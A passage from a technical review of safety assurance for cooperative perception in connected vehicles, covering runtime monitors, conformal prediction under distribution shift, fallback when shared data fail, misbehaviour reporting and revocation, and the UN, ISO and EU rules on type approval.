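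A simple remedy is for carmakers to let the car use only a short list of subnetworks and test every one. The attacker has to target a subnetwork that the car will actually use, and the manufacturer knows the switching rule at least as well as the attacker does. This restriction makes the system somewhat less flexible, and testers still have to find any backdoor within each network, but it reduces the number of subnetworks to test from $10^{19}$ to perhaps five.

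### What an explanation adds

Huang and colleagues define trustworthiness as certification plus explanation. Certification happens before a product goes on sale, while explanation continues throughout the product's life, especially when investigators want to know why it behaved unexpectedly. For neural networks, an explanation usually shows which parts of the input most influenced an output.

Explaining a model's output can reveal a fault that its test score does not show. If a misbehaviour detector scores 98% but an explanation shows that it relies mainly on the sender's street coordinates, engineers have good reason to expect it to perform poorly in another city. After an accident, an explanation can show investigators whether a false bounding box came from the car's own lidar or from data sent by a nearby vehicle.

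An explanation covers only one output, however, and does not limit how often the model fails on others. A hundred sensible explanations cover a hundred outputs, with the same limits as any sample of that size. Explanations can also mislead. A common method leaves out one input at a time and measures how much the output changes. Suppose two attackers report the same false car, and either report is enough to make it appear. The false car remains when either attacker's data is removed alone, so the method gives both attackers an influence of zero.

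A more careful method averages each neighbour's effect over all possible groups and gives each attacker half the blame. With ten neighbours, this takes 1,024 runs of the model, which is feasible when investigating an accident afterwards but too slow for a car deciding whether to brake.

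## Monitoring, fallback and approval after deployment

A manufacturer that cannot prove in advance that a system is safe can use a runtime monitor, a program that checks the system while the car is driving, and have the car rely less on shared data when something looks wrong. A monitor is only a partial substitute for a proof, because it has to detect the problem in time and the car needs a safer fallback.

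### What a monitor can measure

Some warning signs are easy for a car to measure and compare with a fixed limit, such as message age, the share of lost packets, the processing time per frame and the number of boxes the detector proposes. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) tested shared perception on 32 routes, some with late messages and wrong position estimates, and found potential vulnerabilities in key components.

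It is hard to tell whether a neural network's output is correct. Object detectors attach a confidence score to each bounding box, but a network can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. One remedy is a deep ensemble, in which engineers train several networks separately and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. *Safe Adaptive Cruise Control Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) passes an error margin from such an ensemble to the controller that sets the car's acceleration. Five networks need about five times as much computing as one, and if they learned from the same data, they may all make the same mistake. Drift detection can also warn that traffic has changed.

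A monitor also makes errors. Suppose that shared perception is dangerously wrong in one frame out of 1,000, which is 36 frames an hour at ten frames a second. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the good frames misses about four dangerous frames and raises about 360 false alarms every hour.

### A set that contains the truth nine times out of ten

Conformal prediction turns a rough measure of uncertainty into a set of possible answers with a known error rate. It works with any model:

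1. Engineers collect $n$ labelled cases that the model did not train on and give each a score $s$, for example the distance in metres between the predicted and the true position of a car.
2. They sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counted from the smallest, as the threshold $\hat q$. Here $\alpha$ is the error rate they are willing to accept.
3. For a new input $x$, the set $C(x)$ contains every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$. In the example, this is a circle of radius $\hat q$ around the predicted position.

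If the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely, then

$$\Pr\,[\,Y \in C(X)\,] \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 old cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and the set contains the truth if it takes one of the first 90, which has a probability of 90%.

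Researchers have already applied the method to cooperating vehicles. *Collaborative Multi-Object Tracking with Conformal Uncertainty Propagation* (2023) scales each box's margin with the network's estimate of the error and passes the result to the tracker. *UNCAP* (2025) uses calibrated confidence to estimate how useful another vehicle's information would be.

The guarantee averages over both driving situations and the calibration cases that engineers happened to collect. Because it averages over situations, a method with 90% coverage could contain the true position of 94.4% of ordinary vehicles but only 50% of the one in ten that behave unusually. To measure the effect of the calibration cases, *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drew 1,000 random calibration sets from nuScenes, a dataset of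 recorded city driving. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 55% of the sets gave a threshold that covered at least 90% of the remaining vehicles. Corrections for this raised the share to between 89% and 100% and enlarged the circle's radius from 24.0 m to between 24.8 and 26.8 m.

A circle with a 24 m radius covers several lanes, so a planner could do little with it. The circles were this large because the test predicted positions six seconds ahead by assuming constant speed and heading. A good neural network would probably give smaller circles, but the coverage guarantee would be the same because it does not limit their size.

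### A threshold from straight roads

Exchangeability fails when traffic changes between calibration and use. Long and colleagues calibrated the threshold on vehicles driving straight and tested it on turning vehicles. Coverage fell from the 90% target to 66.9%, so the set missed the true position more than three times as often as intended. Moving from Boston to Singapore hardly changed the errors. It is therefore more useful to know what the surrounding vehicles are doing than whether the car is in a new city.

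A shift can also make the sets too cautious. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) calibrated on nuScenes vehicles slower than 5 m/s and tested on faster ones, which follow straighter paths, and coverage rose to 99.8%. The paper concludes that coverage never falls under a speed shift, but it gives results for only one direction. A threshold calibrated on fast traffic, which is more predictable, would presumably be too small for slow traffic. The paper also kept coverage near 90% in five unfamiliar pedestrian scenes, but it used half of each new scene's data for calibration. That is good evidence for calibrating locally, which a roadside unit can do more easily than a passing car.

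Engineers can enlarge the set in advance to allow for a shift. In the turning test, Long and colleagues' corrections restored average coverage to between 90.5% and 96.9%, but they increased the radius from 20 m to between 30 and 37 m, so the largest circle has more than three times the original area. All these corrections assume a limit on the size of the shift, which nobody can measure for future traffic. *When Environments Shift* (2026) builds a planner on a similar correction, and its guarantee also holds only if the difference between calibration and use stays within the assumed limit.

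An insider attacker violates the assumption more severely than a change of road does. If a prediction set allows for errors of up to 1 m, the attacker can aim for a 2 m error every time. Coverage could then be 90% in ordinary traffic but zero for the vehicles under attack.

### Adjusting the error rate while driving

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability and correct the sets as results come in. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the set at time $t$ missed the truth and 0 if it did not. The method replaces the fixed $\alpha$ with a working value that changes after every prediction:

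$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

A miss lowers $\alpha_t$ and enlarges the next set, while a success shrinks the next set slightly. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and the paper's step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, it takes nine successes to offset one miss.

After $T$ predictions, the average error rate satisfies

$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \;\le\; \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

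This holds for any sequence of data, even one chosen by an attacker. In tests on daily stock prices, the method kept coverage close to 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, when a fixed threshold failed for some stocks.

Cars have less time to make predictions than stock traders do. If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.1, the right side is $181/T$. Contact with an oncoming car lasts ten seconds, long enough for about 100 predictions, so the bound is 1.81, which is too large to rule out any value of the average. To guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target, the car needs 18,100 predictions, which take half an hour at ten a second.

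It could reach that number in 36 seconds by pooling the predictions for 50 neighbours. But a pooled error rate of 10% could mean that every prediction for five of those neighbours is wrong.

The correction also takes time when conditions suddenly get worse. Starting from $\alpha_t = 0.1$, the method can miss 23 times in a row before it treats every answer as possible. That takes 2.3 seconds, in which a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 69 m. If a long stretch of easy motorway driving has let $\alpha_t$ rise to 0.5, the method can miss 112 times in a row, which takes longer than the whole encounter with an oncoming car.

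These figures assume immediate feedback. A car can check a six-second forecast only after six seconds, and only if it can still see the other vehicle. It may never learn whether there was a pedestrian behind the lorry it has just passed. Feedback is therefore scarcest for hidden objects, which are the main reason for sharing data. If the car took its feedback from neighbours instead, a dishonest neighbour could influence the correction.

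A method can meet its coverage target exactly over the long run and still be useless at a given moment. For example, a method that returned the whole road nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time would have exactly 90% coverage.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that keeping the average error rate too close to its target can make individual predictions worse. Over a million predictions, a perfectly calibrated method with a 10% error rate would miss about 100,000 times, with a standard deviation of 300 from chance alone. Gibbs and Candès's method must stay within 181 misses of the target, which is possible only if its prediction sets are sometimes larger or smaller than they should be. Gui and colleagues show that a looser limit, under which the average approaches its target no faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$, avoids this problem when conditions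 are stable.

Later versions of online conformal inference react faster to distribution shift (*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025)) or keep coverage near the target over shorter periods (*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022)). They still control only average coverage, so a car can use them to decide how much to trust its predictions in general, but not to show that it is safe to pull out at a particular moment.

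### What the car loses when it stops sharing

When a monitor raises an alarm, the simplest response is to use only the ego vehicle's own sensors. *Agentic LinkDreamer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting loss in performance on V2X-Real, the dataset of real recordings. In each frame, its system chooses one of five options: use the ego vehicle's own data, reuse the last features received from the other vehicle (shifted to allow for movement), use features predicted by a neural network, request a short summary, or request the full features.

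The switching rule first excludes options that are impossible or too risky. Requests are allowed only with a working link and enough radio capacity, and predicted features only while their estimated uncertainty stays below a threshold. Every option must also meet a time limit. The controller then picks the option with the highest score, which depends on factors such as the age of the stored data and how much the other vehicle is likely to add. The table gives average precision during link outages, in per cent, at the two usual overlap thresholds.

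| Method | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation, as if the link had held | 91.60 | 77.44 |
| Own sensors only | 83.40 | 65.59 |
| Last features received, shifted | 85.10 | 70.80 |
| Predicted features, always used | 86.45 | 62.70 |
| LinkDreamer | 90.95 | 73.31 |

Falling back to the car's own sensors lowers the detection score by 8 points at the looser threshold and 12 at the stricter one. With predicted features, the car finds more objects than it does alone but places them less accurately, so at the stricter threshold it performs worse than with no shared data. According to the abstract, LinkDreamer recovers 92.9% of the loss caused by the outage, but that figure is for the looser threshold. The same calculation gives only 54% at the stricter one.

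Shared data also lose value quickly as they age. After an outage of seven to ten frames, the shifted features scored 80.3% at the looser threshold, below the 83.4% that the car's own sensors averaged over all outages. A reasonable first rule would be to discard shared data after about six frames.

This test covered link outages but not attacks. V2X-Real contains no radio measurements, so Liu and colleagues derived the outages from the distance between the vehicles and the objects in the way. Attacks would be harder to detect, because false data arrive over a link that works perfectly.

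Average precision also understates how much detection suffers around obstacles when a car loses outside help. If the car detects 92 of 100 objects with help and 84 alone, the eight it loses are likely to be behind parked vans or around corners.

A safe fallback therefore has to change the car's speed as well as its data source. Suppose a car needs half a second to react and brakes at 8 m/s². If its own sensors cover 15 m ahead at a corner, it can stop in time from 12 m/s. Data from a neighbouring car that extend the view to 35 m would allow 20 m/s. If the car loses the data at that speed, it travels 26 m before it has slowed to 12 m/s, which is farther than the 15 m its own sensors cover. A car that never drives faster than its own sensors allow avoids this problem. It can still use shared data to slow down earlier, but it gives up the higher speed that collaboration could allow.

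### Time for a second opinion

The car should also continuously run detection from its own sensors, because starting it after a failure may take too long. On a test vehicle's computer, the shared perception models that CP-FREEZER attacked normally took 0.04 to 0.05 seconds per frame. Detection from the car's own data should take no longer, so running both in sequence would take up to 0.1 seconds, the entire interval between frames at ten frames per second.

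A consistency check such as CAD, which took 92 milliseconds on similar hardware, would bring the total to about 190 milliseconds. A car at 30 m/s travels almost 6 m in that time. Parallel processing would shorten the delay but requires more powerful hardware in every car. Detection from the car's own sensors also needs reserved computing capacity, or an attack that overloads the processing of shared data would disable both.

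### Making a car fall back on purpose

An attacker may deliberately trigger the fallback to a vehicle's own sensors. Hiding a pedestrian in the fused picture requires a carefully prepared feature map, but a jammed channel, a few late messages or an obvious contradiction may be enough to make the vehicle discard that picture. If the vehicle's own sensors cannot see the pedestrian, either attack leaves the pedestrian undetected.

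The switching rule can make it easier for an attacker to keep a car in fallback. To avoid switching back and forth between two views of the road, a car might return to shared data only after ten clean frames in a row. An attacker who spoils one frame in ten then keeps the car in fallback permanently. A shorter waiting time would force the attacker to spoil more frames, but the car would also switch more often during ordinary radio problems.

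Excluding only one suspicious neighbour, or only the disputed part of the map, keeps more of the useful data. This works if the monitor can identify the source of the problem, which it often cannot do after a missed deadline or when two neighbours contradict each other. An attacker gains less from triggering fallback if the car treats it as an ordinary condition and keeps a suitable speed and distance. The attacker can still slow traffic, and jamming could slow every car within range.

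### From an alarm to a revoked certificate

A fallback protects one car temporarily. To protect others, the car has to report the sender to an authority that can revoke the sender's credentials. *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems* (Boualouache and Engel, 2022) lists standardisation among the open problems.

ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) sets out the European format for such reports. According to ETSI, vehicles and roadside units send their local detections to a central Misbehaviour Authority. In ETSI's published code for the format, a report contains the time it was generated, the place of the last observation and an application-specific part, for example for awareness messages. The reporter signs the report and encrypts it for the authority. Without encryption, a series of reports would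 reveal where the reporting car had been.

In the United States, SAE International's *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (2024) defines a separate reporting format and describes how reporting fits into a wider system for managing misbehaviour. An early criticism of the European scheme is Yoshizawa and Preneel's *Misbehaviour Reporting in ETSI ITS Standard Considered Broken* (2022), but ETSI has issued two versions of the specification since then.

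A report then goes through several stages:

1. The car stores the evidence until it has a connection, which may take seconds or, in a remote area, hours.
2. The authority compares the report with others about the same sender. A single report is rarely enough, so this can take days.
3. The credential authorities work out which vehicle is behind the pseudonym.
4. They stop issuing certificates to that vehicle, put it on a blocklist, or do both.

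Refusing to issue new certificates can take weeks to stop an attacker, because a car that has already stored 12 weekly batches can keep signing messages for up to 12 weeks. A blocklist works sooner, but a car that connects once a day can have a list that is up to a day old. Revocation therefore limits how long an attacker can operate but doesn't protect the first victims.

Acting faster would mean accepting weaker evidence and accusing more honest drivers. Suppose an honest car meets 1,000 connected cars a month and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly reporting it, so it receives one false report a month on average. If the authority revokes a vehicle after three reports in a month, it wrongly revokes 8% of honest cars each month. If it waits for five, the share falls to 0.37%, which would still be about 9,000 of Europe's 2.5 million equipped vehicles every month. Real errors cluster, so a car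 with a damaged antenna would receive far more false reports than average.

Attackers can also file reports. If a report must include the suspect's signed messages, the authority can verify that the suspect sent them, so an attacker can't make them up. But an attacker can still claim that its lidar detected no obstacle where an honest car reported one. One car with 20 valid certificates could send 20 such reports, so the authority has to count vehicles instead of pseudonyms. The directional objects used in TrustFlip would be harder to handle, because they lead honest witnesses to accuse an honest car.

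A wrongly revoked car can still receive warnings, but other cars will ignore the warnings it sends. When the errors look accidental, a notice to have the sensors checked would be a better first step than revocation.

### What approval requires

Before a car goes on sale in Europe, an authority must approve its type. Two United Nations regulations on the security of vehicle software entered into force in January 2021. One of them, UN Regulation 155, requires the manufacturer to run a certified system for managing cybersecurity, assess the risks of each vehicle type, and keep monitoring for attacks after the sale. The manufacturer must report the results of this monitoring to the authority at least once a year. The United States does not apply these regulations, since manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

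Regulation 155 lists threats in an annex, including Sybil attacks and malicious messages from other vehicles. Its main countermeasure against false messages is to verify that they are authentic and unaltered, which does not stop an insider attacker. The manufacturer's own risk assessment can and should go further, but the regulation sets no minimum detection rate for misbehaviour detectors.

UN Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to protect software updates against tampering, record which version each vehicle runs, and determine whether an update affects anything the authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer needs an extension of the approval or a new one.

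Several voluntary standards describe how to produce the evidence. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) sets out a process for managing cybersecurity risks from the first design to the end of support, and manufacturers commonly use it to meet Regulation 155. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a detector failing to recognise an unusual trailer, but excludes attacks. A false object in shared perception can come from an unintentional error or a deliberately false message, so teams working under each standard may both have to analyse the same unnecessary braking.

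ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), which covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, is the most relevant document for neural networks. Its scope includes the choice of training data and monitoring in use. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an autonomous vehicle is acceptably safe, but it does not set a pass mark. A manufacturer could include conformal prediction in such an argument, but it would have to justify the assumption that traffic on the road resembles the calibration data.

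An AI safety component in a car can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act, but the Act leaves the detailed duties to vehicle legislation. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. However, AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic is on the Act's own list of high-risk uses. The same fusion network could therefore fall under vehicle law in a car and directly under the AI Act in a roadside unit that controls traffic.

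All these documents change, and an approval depends on the version that applied when the authority granted it. Two neighbouring cars of different ages may therefore have met different requirements.

### One approved type in a mixed network

Type approval concerns one manufacturer's vehicle, but many failures in shared perception involve vehicles from several manufacturers. *Securing automotive data flow*, a survey of 77 studies by Wu, Fung and colleagues, finds a similar gap in research, where earlier surveys mostly treat the car's internal network, V2X and cloud services separately even though an attack can pass from one to another. For instance, a compromised cloud service could send an update that reaches safety-critical control units.

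Evidence about one vehicle type transfers well to properties that depend on that type alone, such as how fast it brakes or whether it checks signatures. It transfers poorly to fusion, which depends on the pair of vehicles involved, and nobody approves pairs. If 20 connected vehicle types were on the road with three software versions each, the 60 variants would form 1,830 possible pairs, counting pairs of the same variant.

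Manufacturers could instead agree on limits for the data their cars exchange. For example, each might guarantee that the positions its cars report are within 1 m of the truth in 99.9% of messages, and show that its own cars stay safe if neighbouring cars keep to that limit. This would take 60 assessments instead of 1,830. The approach suits the boxes exchanged in late fusion much better than the feature maps exchanged in intermediate fusion. An insider attacker would not keep to the limits, so each manufacturer would also have to show what happens to its cars when at least one neighbour breaks them.

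A software update can make earlier evidence obsolete. Perception tests remain valid if the update changes only the navigation display. But if it replaces the perception network, the old calibration scores no longer apply, and engineers have to compute a new conformal threshold from the new network's predictions. Cars that receive data from the updated vehicle may also need new thresholds, but Regulation 156 requires the manufacturer to assess the update's effects only on its own approved vehicle.

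Manufacturers often limit the risk of an update by releasing it to a small part of the fleet first. If 1% of a fleet of 2.3 million cars receives the update and each car drives for an hour a day, the trial produces 23,000 hours of driving a day, which is very useful for finding faults within a single car. But if the updated cars are spread evenly across the fleet, only about 1% of the fleet cars they meet will also have the update. After the full release, nearly all of them will. A fault that appears only when two updated cars share data could therefore easily go unnoticed in the trial. Releasing the update to most connected cars in one town first would test these encounters too, although a fault would then affect many neighbouring cars at once.
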